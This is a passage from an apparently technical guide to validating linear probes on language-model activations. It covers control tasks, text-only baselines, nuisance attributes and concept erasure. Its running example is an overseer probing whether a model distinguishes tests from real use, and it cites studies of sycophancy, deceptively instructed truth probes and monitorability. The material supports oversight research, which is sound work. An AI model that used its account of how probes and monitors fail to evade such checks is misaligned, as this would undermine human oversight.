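For parts of speech, adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 points on the control task, which uses random tags. The larger probe's small advantage could therefore easily come from memorising. The linear probe also memorised a great deal, since it got 71.2% of the random tags right.

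Reducing the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 left its part-of-speech accuracy almost unchanged at 97.2%, but lowered its accuracy on the control task's random tags to 80.6%. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also helped on the part-of-speech task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help. With dropout, the probe with one hidden layer got slightly more of the random tags right, at 93.4%.

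Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first context-sensitive layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises a label for each word. The codelengths reported earlier favoured the first layer, so the two methods can rank layers differently.

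Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy in their 2026 survey. They describe a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, but omit that each label must belong to something that recurs in the test set if the task is to measure memorising. If every input instead gets its own random label, control accuracy on new inputs is always close to chance, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance.

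The overseer reads each activation at the last token, and many texts share the same last token, such as a full stop, a question mark or a bracket. A control task could give each distinct last token a random label. A high score on this task would show that the probe can memorise a label for each last token, but not that it did so on the real task. The overseer should therefore also predict the real label from the last token alone. If this removes only 0.05 bits of uncertainty about the label, memorising last tokens can't explain much of the probe's 0.65 bits.

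### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues objected that a probe that only memorises solves the control task as well as any probe can. It looks up the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for words it hasn't seen. If 97% of the words in the test set appeared in training and the guess is right for 10% of the others, it scores 97.3% without learning any weights. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise badly. But people also memorise much of their language, including the meanings of words, so Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise a probe for memorising.

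They also considered the control task too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same tag.

The two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same errors. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their nonlinear probe often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspected that the probe was combining separate cues for plurals and for names into a distinction that was not represented in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the nonlinear probe was more accurate overall, so a simpler probe would mislead researchers more often.

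Pimentel and colleagues are right if the aim is to estimate mutual information, since how a probe reaches its predictions doesn't affect that estimate. But if the probe has memorized a lookup table from its labels, its predictions are weak evidence about what the model computes. The overseer's training and held-out sets contain different sources, so memorizing sources can't lower the held-out loss. Where such a split is possible, it is usually better than a control task, which only shows how much the probe could have memorized.

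### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues preferred to keep the real labels and change the input. Their control function, c, replaces each activation with something simpler that it determines, such as a fixed vector for the word at that position. They call the information lost in this replacement the gain:

gain = I(Y; A) − I(Y; c(A)) = H(Y | c(A)) − H(Y | A)

The gain can't be negative, by the data-processing inequality. For parts of speech, it is the number of bits that context adds to the word itself. We estimate the gain by training one probe on the fixed vectors and another on the activations, then subtracting the activation probe's loss from the fixed-vector probe's loss.

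In English, the probe on fastText's fixed word vectors had a loss of 0.39 bits and the probe on multilingual BERT's activations had a loss of 0.23 bits, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the label's entropy. Pimentel and colleagues made the same comparison in all eleven languages mentioned earlier, and repeated it for the type of grammatical relation between two words. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the one that did best on development data.

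| Language | Part of speech: gain in bits (% of entropy) | Grammatical relation: gain in bits (% of entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Indonesian | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Korean | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
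| Tamil | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |
| Urdu | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |

As noted earlier, the negative values must be errors, because one probe can fall further short of the truth than the other:

estimated gain = true gain + divergence of the probe on c(A) − divergence of the probe on A

In Turkish, the estimated gain is −0.13 bits, but the true gain is at least zero. Sampling error aside, the probe on BERT's activations must therefore have underestimated the information in its input by at least 0.13 bits more than the probe on word vectors did. The positive estimates contain the same kind of error and may be too high or too low.

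A second control function shows how large this error can be. It gave each word a vector that only identified the word, so the probe had to learn everything else about the word from the labels. In Tamil, with only 6,329 training words, the gain over this baseline was 0.99 bits, compared with −0.11 over the fastText baseline. The identifying vector holds at least as much information as the fastText vector, which is a function of the word, so the whole 1.10-bit difference arises because the identifying vector is harder to learn from.

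For a fixed predictive family, a negative difference can be real, which is why conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes.

In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) argued that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. If both use losses and the randomisation is perfect, their errors differ only by terms that don't depend on the activations. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlations between selectivity and gain were only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language, though Zhu and Rudzicz concluded that the two agree well. Correlations between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion were similarly low, at 0.06 to 0.18.

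Their proof also assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. This isn't true of a word-level control task, which assigns each word a random tag, because the activation usually determines the word and the word determines the tag.

### When the model itself is the probe

This dependence on the activations matters most when the probe is the language model itself. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) used GPT-2 as its own probe. The method appended the word to be tagged to the sentence, and GPT-2 predicted its part of speech as the next token. GPT-2's weights stayed frozen while a prefix of 200 artificial tokens was trained. The paper compared this method with ordinary probes on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

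| Probe | Trained: real task (%) | Trained: control task (%) | Random weights: real task (%) | Random weights: control task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Most common tag | 12.58 | 6.58 | 12.58 | 6.58 |

The prompted model has the lowest selectivity of the three probes, at 19.80 points against 24.43 and 40.81. But when the model's weights are random, prompting does little better than guessing the most common tag, so the prefix seems to learn very little without the trained weights.

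This is probably because a trained model is good at recognising words and connecting them with outputs, and the prefix can direct that ability toward random tags as well as real ones. A model with random weights lacks that ability. The ordinary probes also did worse on the control task when the weights were random, so control accuracy shouldn't be used as a measure of the probe alone. It measures how easily a particular probe can memorise from particular activations.

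### What other baselines rule out

Probing an untrained copy of the model shows how much a probe can extract without anything the model learned in training. In the GPT-2 experiments, the nonlinear probe scored 47.89% on random weights, far above the 12.58% for guessing the most common tag, because even random layers preserve a good deal of information about which words are present. Similarly, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT model with random weights. The paper proposes testing every finding against randomised networks, and reports that this removes some false discoveries from probing and makes many effects much smaller.

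Researchers can also use intermediate baselines, such as a model with only some layers randomised or a checkpoint from partway through training, to help show where and when the information became easy to read. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses a model with random layers as the floor and a fully fine-tuned model as the ceiling, and scores the frozen trained model between them.

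Predictors that see only the text are a stricter test for many concepts. The usual choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give more weight to rarer words. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compared several baselines for a probe that identifies ten emotions:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| TF-IDF classifier | 54.6 |
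| Probe on the starting vectors | 54.5 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |

Word counts alone account for about five-sixths of the 53-point improvement over chance, and the later layers add nine points. A reader who saw only the shuffled-label result would credit the activations with all 53 points.

The margin was even smaller in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), where probes for flattering or overly agreeable responses beat a TF-IDF classifier by only 0.01 to 0.03 AUC in Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 in Llama. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found a clearer advantage for sentiment, with an AUC of 0.97 for a method using activations and 0.83 for TF-IDF. Word counts miss combinations such as "not bad". The text classifier also needs a fair number of labels. In the same paper, its AUC for toxic language was 0.904 with about 5,000 labels and 0.836 with 500.

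*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence of information inside the model if and only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. This is a sensible minimum, but it isn't enough on its own. A stronger text classifier might close the gap, since the text normally holds as much information as the activations. And a probe that only ties with the text classifier may still be reading something that the model uses. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model saw benchmark questions in training, recommends the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences, as well as a random-label task. The overseer should follow this advice, because texts from tests and from real use may also differ in many superficial ways.

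Random directions are a much weaker baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* replaced its trained probe for test contexts with random directions at every layer of six models, and their AUC stayed close to 0.5. The average has to be about 0.5, because reversing a direction turns an AUC of 0.6 into 0.4. Only the narrow spread is informative, because it shows that few directions separate the texts. The trained direction might still reflect only vocabulary. A random projection instead compresses the activation into a smaller number of random combinations of its values. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that this keeps part of the original information, so the projection's score isn't a chance level.

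A probe can also use position as a shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether the resulting answer was correct, and trained linear probes to predict this label. The probes' average AUC over 25 tasks was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

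Earlier activations produced correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this with two controls. One gave every activation at the same position the same random label, and probes reached an AUC of about 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen. The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and labels. With these labels, the AUC was only 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen. Differences in success rate between positions therefore explain little of the probes' performance. The data split also kept all activations from a question together, so a probe couldn't benefit from training on other steps of the same reasoning.

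The shuffled-position control is more informative because it measures how much accuracy a probe can get from the shortcut alone. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar control, swapping whole series of labels between sequences, for small models that track a changing state, such as whether a sequence so far has an odd number of ones. On this task, the control probes' accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

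### Readers that answer in words

A language model that describes activations in words is a probe with very high capacity, and it also draws on its own knowledge of the world. In the 2025 study discussed earlier, Li and colleagues also used less fanciful invented people. When the facts that a target model had learned about these people matched what their names suggested, the better method named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people and trained a new target on them, the same method was right only 3% of the time. The describing model's answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones, even though the new target had learned the shuffled ones, so the answers came largely from the describing model's own associations with the names.

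The result doesn't show that the activations contained the facts in an accessible form. In a related test with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a logistic-regression probe trained on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The choice of activations may therefore explain part of the failure.

Broader training seems to help. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained describing models on about a million examples of several kinds, then tested them on target models with secrets that did not appear in the text. In one test, each of 20 targets hinted at a secret word but never said it. The describing model named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the target's internals. It had never trained on activations from these targets, so it is unlikely to have named the words from its own knowledge.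 Descriptions can therefore convey what a target has learned, though in this test they usually failed to.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, adds a control for what a reader can guess without the activation. In the study, a system wrote English explanations of activations, and monitors given these explanations had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of similar false ones. Each monitor's floor was its score when the explanations were shuffled between conversations. The gain is the fraction of the gap between this floor and a perfect score that the monitor closed with unshuffled explanations. If a monitor scored 40% with shuffled explanations and 47% with unshuffled ones, the gain would be 7/60, or about 12%.

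A language model judging the accounts had a gain of 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B when it read the explanations, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. However, they never mentioned a hint in the prompt, even though a linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the model's answer.

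An overseer who uses a system that answers questions about a target model's activations should always also ask the same questions with the wrong activation, and with the text alone. If the answers are equally accurate in either case, they are not evidence about the target's activations.

### Which controls to run, and when to stop

The overseer can begin with the controls that take the least work, since the later ones are pointless if the probe fails these. Every control should use the same probe, data split and number of labels as the real measurement.

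1. **Compare the held-out loss with the label's entropy.** If the interval for the difference, calculated over sources, includes zero, the overseer can't claim that the probe reads the concept at all. With 0.65 bits and a lower limit of 0.55, the overseer can continue.
2. **Shuffle the labels between whole sources.** Repeat the entire procedure at least 100 times, including the choice of layer. If more than 5% of the shuffled runs match the real score, stop here. Shuffling single texts would make chance results look too rare. A probe that gives every text from a source the same answer has a 17% chance of being right on at least seven of ten sources by luck.
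3. **Train predictors on the text alone.** Use word counts and the strongest text classifier available. If the probe isn't clearly better, drop any claim that the activations reveal more than the text does. The probe may still work as a monitor, but so would the text classifier.
4. **Look for anything that recurs on both sides of the split**, such as last tokens, templates or positions. Measure how well it predicts the real label by itself, and run a control task to see how easily the probe can memorise it. If the shortcut matches the probe's score, drop the claim that the probe reads the concept, or collect a test set without the shortcut.
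5. **Probe an untrained copy of the model.** If the score is about the same, drop any claim that the model learned to represent the concept in training.

The overseer should decide in advance how far a probe must beat a baseline to count as clearly better. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat a TF-IDF classifier by at least ten percentage points. That number is arbitrary, but fixing a threshold prevents researchers from lowering it after they see the results.

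Suppose that word counts remove 0.40 bits of the overseer's uncertainty, as before, while a fine-tuned text classifier removes 0.63 bits and a probe on an untrained copy of the model removes 0.30. The overseer can report that a linear probe can read the distinction from the trained model's activations, and that training made it easier to read. But this probe removes only 0.02 bits more than the best text classifier, which is well within the margin of error, so the overseer can't claim that the activations provide any information about a text's origin beyond what the text itself provides.

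## Testing what the score tracks and whether the model uses it

The controls so far show that a linear probe can tell tests from real use, but the probe might be detecting something that merely accompanies tests. Suppose 90% of the overseer's tests are multiple-choice questions, but only 10% of real-use texts are. A probe that detected only this format would be right on 90% of texts and remove 0.531 bits of uncertainty about whether a text is a test, which is most of the overseer's 0.65 bits.

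The model might also not use the distinction. No estimate of information can settle either question by itself. The overseer has to find out what the probe detects by editing texts and seeing how the probe's score changes, and what the model uses by editing activations and seeing how the model's output changes.

### Two scores that rank perfectly

The multiple-choice format is a nuisance attribute here, a property distinct from the concept but correlated with it in the data. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses two simple scores to show why accuracy can't reveal that a probe depends on such an attribute. Let T be 1 for a test and 0 for real use, and let N be 1 for a multiple-choice text and 0 for any other:

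s₁ = T

s₂ = T + 0.6N

(Any number between 0 and 1 would work in place of 0.6.) Every test has an s₂ of at least 1, and every text from real use has an s₂ of at most 0.6. Both scores therefore rank all the tests above all the other texts, for an AUC of 1. A cut-off of 0.8 recovers every label from either score, so each carries the full 1 bit of information about the label. Conditional probing with the format as its baseline can't distinguish the scores either, since both provide all the information about the label that the format doesn't. But if someone rewrites a multiple-choice test as an open question, s₁ stays at 1 while s₂ falls from 1.6 to 1.

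### Editing only the nuisance

Klein looked for this difference in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four pairs of concept and nuisance attribute. For each pair, Klein trained 70 kinds of linear probe on texts in which the two agreed 90% of the time, then took other texts and changed only the nuisance. People had already written the edits for the restaurant reviews. For the rest, a language model swapped pronouns and names or rephrased a few words. Two language models judged the edits, and Klein kept only those that both accepted. The measure is

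nuisance sensitivity = average change in score after the edit / average gap in score between the two classes

At a sensitivity of 1, changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the concept does. The table covers only probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

| Concept | Nuisance attribute | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service in restaurant reviews | Opinion of the food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
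| Surgeon or nurse in biographies | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative opinion in product reviews | Negations such as "not" | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative opinion in product reviews | First-person words | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

Swapping neutral words for synonyms typically moved the scores by 0.01 to 0.06, but with Qwen, rewriting only what a review said about the food could move the "service" score most of the way to the other class.

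A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to its sensitivity. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, so more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive in some settings and more sensitive in others. Checking that the score responds to the concept didn't help either. In the restaurant reviews, edits to the opinion of the service moved every near-best score by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, while edits to the opinion of the food moved them by −0.10 to 0.89.

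The sensitivity came mainly from the probes' training texts. In ordinary product reviews, negations appear in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both (66% and 68%). But when Klein tied each attribute equally closely to negative opinions in training, probes became more sensitive to first-person words than to negations.

Klein also trained probes to detect toxic comments, using data in which toxicity usually coincided with a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The most accurate probes tended to rate harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. An overseer who used such a probe to filter comments would largely be filtering by topic.

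The edits are the weakest part of the study. The two judges' decisions agreed only poorly to moderately, and both accepted just 86 of the 210 restaurant review edits. But when Klein compared the judges with human labels on a larger set of these reviews, 94% of the accepted edits were correct. The ranking of the probes stayed much the same whichever filter Klein applied.

### Making a probe less sensitive

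The most direct remedy is to remove the correlation from the training data. When Klein trained on texts in which the concept and the nuisance were independent, the near-best probes' average sensitivity stayed within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and product reviews. For the restaurant reviews, it was still 0.02 to 0.28 with Qwen. One likely reason is that the activations represent the two opinions in similar directions (cosine 0.65 to 0.83, where 1 means the same direction).

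This remedy can mean discarding a lot of data. The overseer's 1,600 training texts consist of 720 multiple-choice tests, 80 other tests, 80 multiple-choice texts from real use and 720 other texts from real use. Keeping equal numbers of each would leave only 320 texts. Collecting more open-ended tests and more multiple-choice questions from real users would be better.

If that isn't possible, the overseer can choose between probes using the texts where the concept and the nuisance disagree. There should be about 80 of these among the 800 development texts. A probe that detected only the format would rank them backwards, for an AUC of 0. Klein chose probes by their AUC on such texts. The candidates included probes trained after removing the directions that separate the nuisance within each class. With Qwen, this lowered the chosen probe's sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.34 in the restaurant reviews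 and from 0.22 to 0.03 in the biographies. It reduced the ordinary AUC by at most 0.007 on average.

A high AUC on the disagreeing texts isn't enough, because a score that reversed the nuisance would also rank them perfectly. The overseer should check the AUC on all texts too. These remedies require someone to name the nuisance in advance. A probe that ignores the multiple-choice format may still respond to the length of the text or the politeness of the request.

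### Predicting activations from several properties

With several plausible nuisances, it can help to run the probe in reverse. The encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability* predicts all the numbers in an activation from several properties of the text at once, using a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The researchers then leave out one property at a time and refit:

contribution of a property = unexplained variance without it − unexplained variance with all properties

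Suppose the overseer's encoding probe leaves 60% of the variance unexplained. If removing the format from the probe's inputs raises this to 66%, but removing the test label raises it only to 60.1%, the label adds almost nothing to what the format already explains.

The researchers applied this to BERT and to wav2vec2, a speech model. In wav2vec2, ordinary probes at the best layer for each property identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3% (averaged over classes). But speech sounds contributed more to the activations than speaker identity did. After wav2vec2 was trained to identify speakers, its top layers held almost only speaker identity by this measure, though ordinary probes could still decode speech sounds from them. In BERT, grammar contributed something beyond the words themselves, so word identity can't fully explain why probes can decode grammar.

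The contributions depend on how many numbers describe each property, and a linear regression may miss part of the relationship. A direction that accounts for only 0.1% of an activation's variance could still determine the model's answer, so an encoding probe can't replace a test of whether the model uses a property.

### Right answer inside, wrong answer out

A model can fail to use information that a probe can read. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models prompts that assigned a word to each of two keys, with filler text after each assignment, and then asked for the first key's word. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B often named the wrong word. When it did, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing among the roughly 50 possible words.

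The prompt determines the right word, so a probe with unlimited power could recover it from any layer. But the same kind of probe scored 2% on the starting vectors and 8% at a middle layer, so the model had mostly retrieved the word before it gave a different one. The effect was weaker elsewhere, with the probe scoring 39% with 512 tokens of filler, and 35% and 12% on a second task in which the prompt kept reassigning the same key.

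Karim and colleagues describe this as a gap between available information, I(Y; A), and used information, I(Y; output). Fano's inequality gives at least about 0.6 bits for the model's choices among the possible words, and the same formula gives about 3.3 bits for the probe. The probe's figure covers only trials with wrong answers, so the two aren't strictly comparable. "Used" is a loose name for I(Y; output), because a model that always answers the opposite of the truth still has an output with 1 bit of information about the truth.

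With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400, so the model was able to give the answer. All of these results come from artificial prompts, and Karim and colleagues don't claim that they explain errors on ordinary long documents.

Other studies found the same gap by pushing activations along a probe's direction. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a linear probe could read a condition from a Gemma model's activations, but steering along the probe's direction did not control the model's answers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 14B, the directions that encoded a word's broader category often had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

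### Sensitivity of the training loss

The gradient of a model's loss shows how small changes to an activation would affect its predictions, so it might indicate whether the model uses a concept. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use this gradient to define Concept Energy in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They calculate what share of the squared gradient lies along the directions that a linear probe uses, divide it by the share expected for the same number of random directions, and take the base-2 logarithm of the result. They then subtract the same quantity for a control task.

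Suppose a probe uses 10 of 1,000 dimensions, so random directions would capture 1% of the squared gradient. If the probe's directions capture 8% and the control task's capture 2%, Concept Energy is log₂ 8 − log₂ 2 = 2.

Wang and colleagues followed 12 concepts through the training of two Pythia models. Concept Energy reached its first peak before decodability rose fastest for 11 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. The order was much less clear when they used the point at which half the total Concept Energy had accumulated, which came first for only 4 concepts in each model.

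They warn that Concept Energy "should not be cited as evidence that the model uses a concept", because a gradient describes only very small changes and the directions may include correlates of the concept. In their data, decodability also did not always track behaviour. Early in training, the models' predictions approached the overall token frequencies and then moved away from them, but those frequencies remained easy to decode.

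### Removing a concept and watching the output

A more direct way to test whether the model uses the information is to remove it and let the model continue. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, deleted the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no classifier did clearly better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

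Removing any directions can lower accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Each activation had 768 dimensions, and BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal (%) | Word accuracy, property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
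| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer, yet removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech hurt performance far more than random deletion did. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence, because it involved removing 738 of 768 directions, which destroys nearly all the information in the representation.

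Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing a property hurt the model's performance. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a property can be easy to decode at a layer even when the model's output doesn't depend on the property at that layer.

### Erasing a concept with one formula

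Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a much smaller edit. They proved that linear probes can gain nothing from activations, under cross-entropy or any other convex loss, if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the label. Equal averages are enough because replacing every activation with its class average can't raise a linear probe's expected loss. If the averages are equal, the probe then gets the same input every time and can do no better than a constant guess.

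For a yes-or-no concept, the edit that achieves this with the smallest average squared change is

r(a) = a − δ · [v · (a − μ)] / [v · δ], where v = Σ⁻¹δ

Here δ is the difference between the two class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose an activation has two numbers, y + z and z, where y is +1 for tests and −1 for real use and z is noise. Setting the first number to zero would remove both y and the noise in that number. The formula instead uses the second number to separate y from the noise, so it subtracts only y and leaves both numbers equal to z.

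In BERT, Belrose and colleagues needed to remove only 17 dimensions to erase part-of-speech information. The repeated deletion that Elazar and colleagues used removed 360, and classifiers could still identify parts of speech better than by guessing. Repeated deletion harmed the model most at layer 6, while Belrose and colleagues' method harmed it most at layer 11. A later comparison, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), found that in two of three cases, random deletion harmed the model more than repeated deletion did. This didn't happen with the more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE.

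The edit is small enough to apply at every layer. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech throughout LLaMA 7B, its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B, erasing parts of speech raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20. A predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies would have a loss of 2.66 on the same data. A model missing only parts of speech should hardly do worse than this predictor, so even this small edit probably causes some other damage.

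### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two classes can have the same average but different distributions. In the earlier example, with two numbers that are each +1 or −1 and a label for whether they agree, both classes already average zero. The formula therefore changes nothing, and a small network can still extract the full bit. The model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may be able to do the same.

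Even a linear score can still help sort texts after erasure. Suppose the score is 0 for every text from real use, −1 for 90% of tests, and 9 for the other 10%. Both classes average zero, so no linear probe can reduce the log loss. But a rule that labels every score below −0.5 a test is right 95% of the time when the two classes are the same size. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUC, which measures ranking.

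Information can also survive erasure within groups. If a number is higher for tests than for other texts in English but lower in French, the differences may cancel overall, in which case erasure will leave them in place. Belrose and colleagues saw something like this when they erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. The gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased activations.

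Stronger erasure is possible, but it can do damage. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) makes a concept steadily harder to recover by keeping fewer dimensions, which risks removing other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes an ideal in which the edited activation is independent of the concept but can be combined with it to reconstruct the original activation. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear reader from recovering a concept without doing damage, unless we know in detail how the data was generated.

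### Which parts of a truth probe matter

A direction can affect the output even if much of what the probe reads along it does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98 in Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned set of 16,384.

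They ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to small changes in each feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. They then removed different sets of features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| 16 features high in both rankings | 13% |
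| 54 features high in both rankings | 27% |
| Features high only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random features | 1% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes weren't a general breakdown. Removing the features that were high only in the probe's ranking moved the probe's score about five times as far as removing the shared features, but changed fewer of the model's answers.

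When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5%. This difference is smaller than the one in the headline figures. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model evidently uses something along that direction.

In a run with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal biased the model toward "False" instead of making it honest. The study covers one probe, one layer and one sparse autoencoder.

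### Collateral damage and backup pathways

An ideal edit would remove all of the concept and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these two goals completeness and selectivity, score each from 0 to 1, and combine them with a harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a reliability of 0. An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64.

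A test for collateral damage should at least compare the deletion with a random deletion of the same size. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output stage. Accuracy recovered for most properties but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so that deletion must have removed other information too.

An edit also affects any unrelated feature that correlates with the labels. The overseer's tests and real-use texts differ in format, so erasing the difference between their average representations also erases part of the format. Comparing matched requests is safer. Suppose the model refuses 80% of harmful requests when an added sentence marks them as tests and 60% when it doesn't. If erasure closes this gap while random deletion leaves it at 20 points, format can't explain the result, because both versions of each request have the same format.

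Other parts of a model can also hide the effect of an edit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer's effect grew and partly made up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation when they disabled single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. The compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss.

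Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some components always counteract a signal in proportion to its strength, and that nothing is being repaired. Suppose one component raises the score for the right answer by 10 points and another responds by lowering it by 3. If we remove the first, the second no longer lowers the score, so the score falls by 7 points instead of 10, as if the model had recovered 3. Whether the cause is repair or this constant counteraction, the overall change understates the direct effect of the removed component.

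### When removing a concept changes nothing

Suppose the overseer erases the distinction between tests and real use from the last-token activation at layer 20, and the model's answers stay the same. The model may still be using the distinction.

Erasing a distinction from one layer may have no effect because the model has already used it. Elazar and colleagues found that removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did no harm, but removing them from some middle layers reduced accuracy when the researchers hid the words BERT had to predict. The model may also recover the distinction later, from other positions or from a nonlinear form. When the researchers removed part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The overseer should therefore erase the distinction at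 every position and layer, then train new probes, including nonlinear ones, on the later activations.

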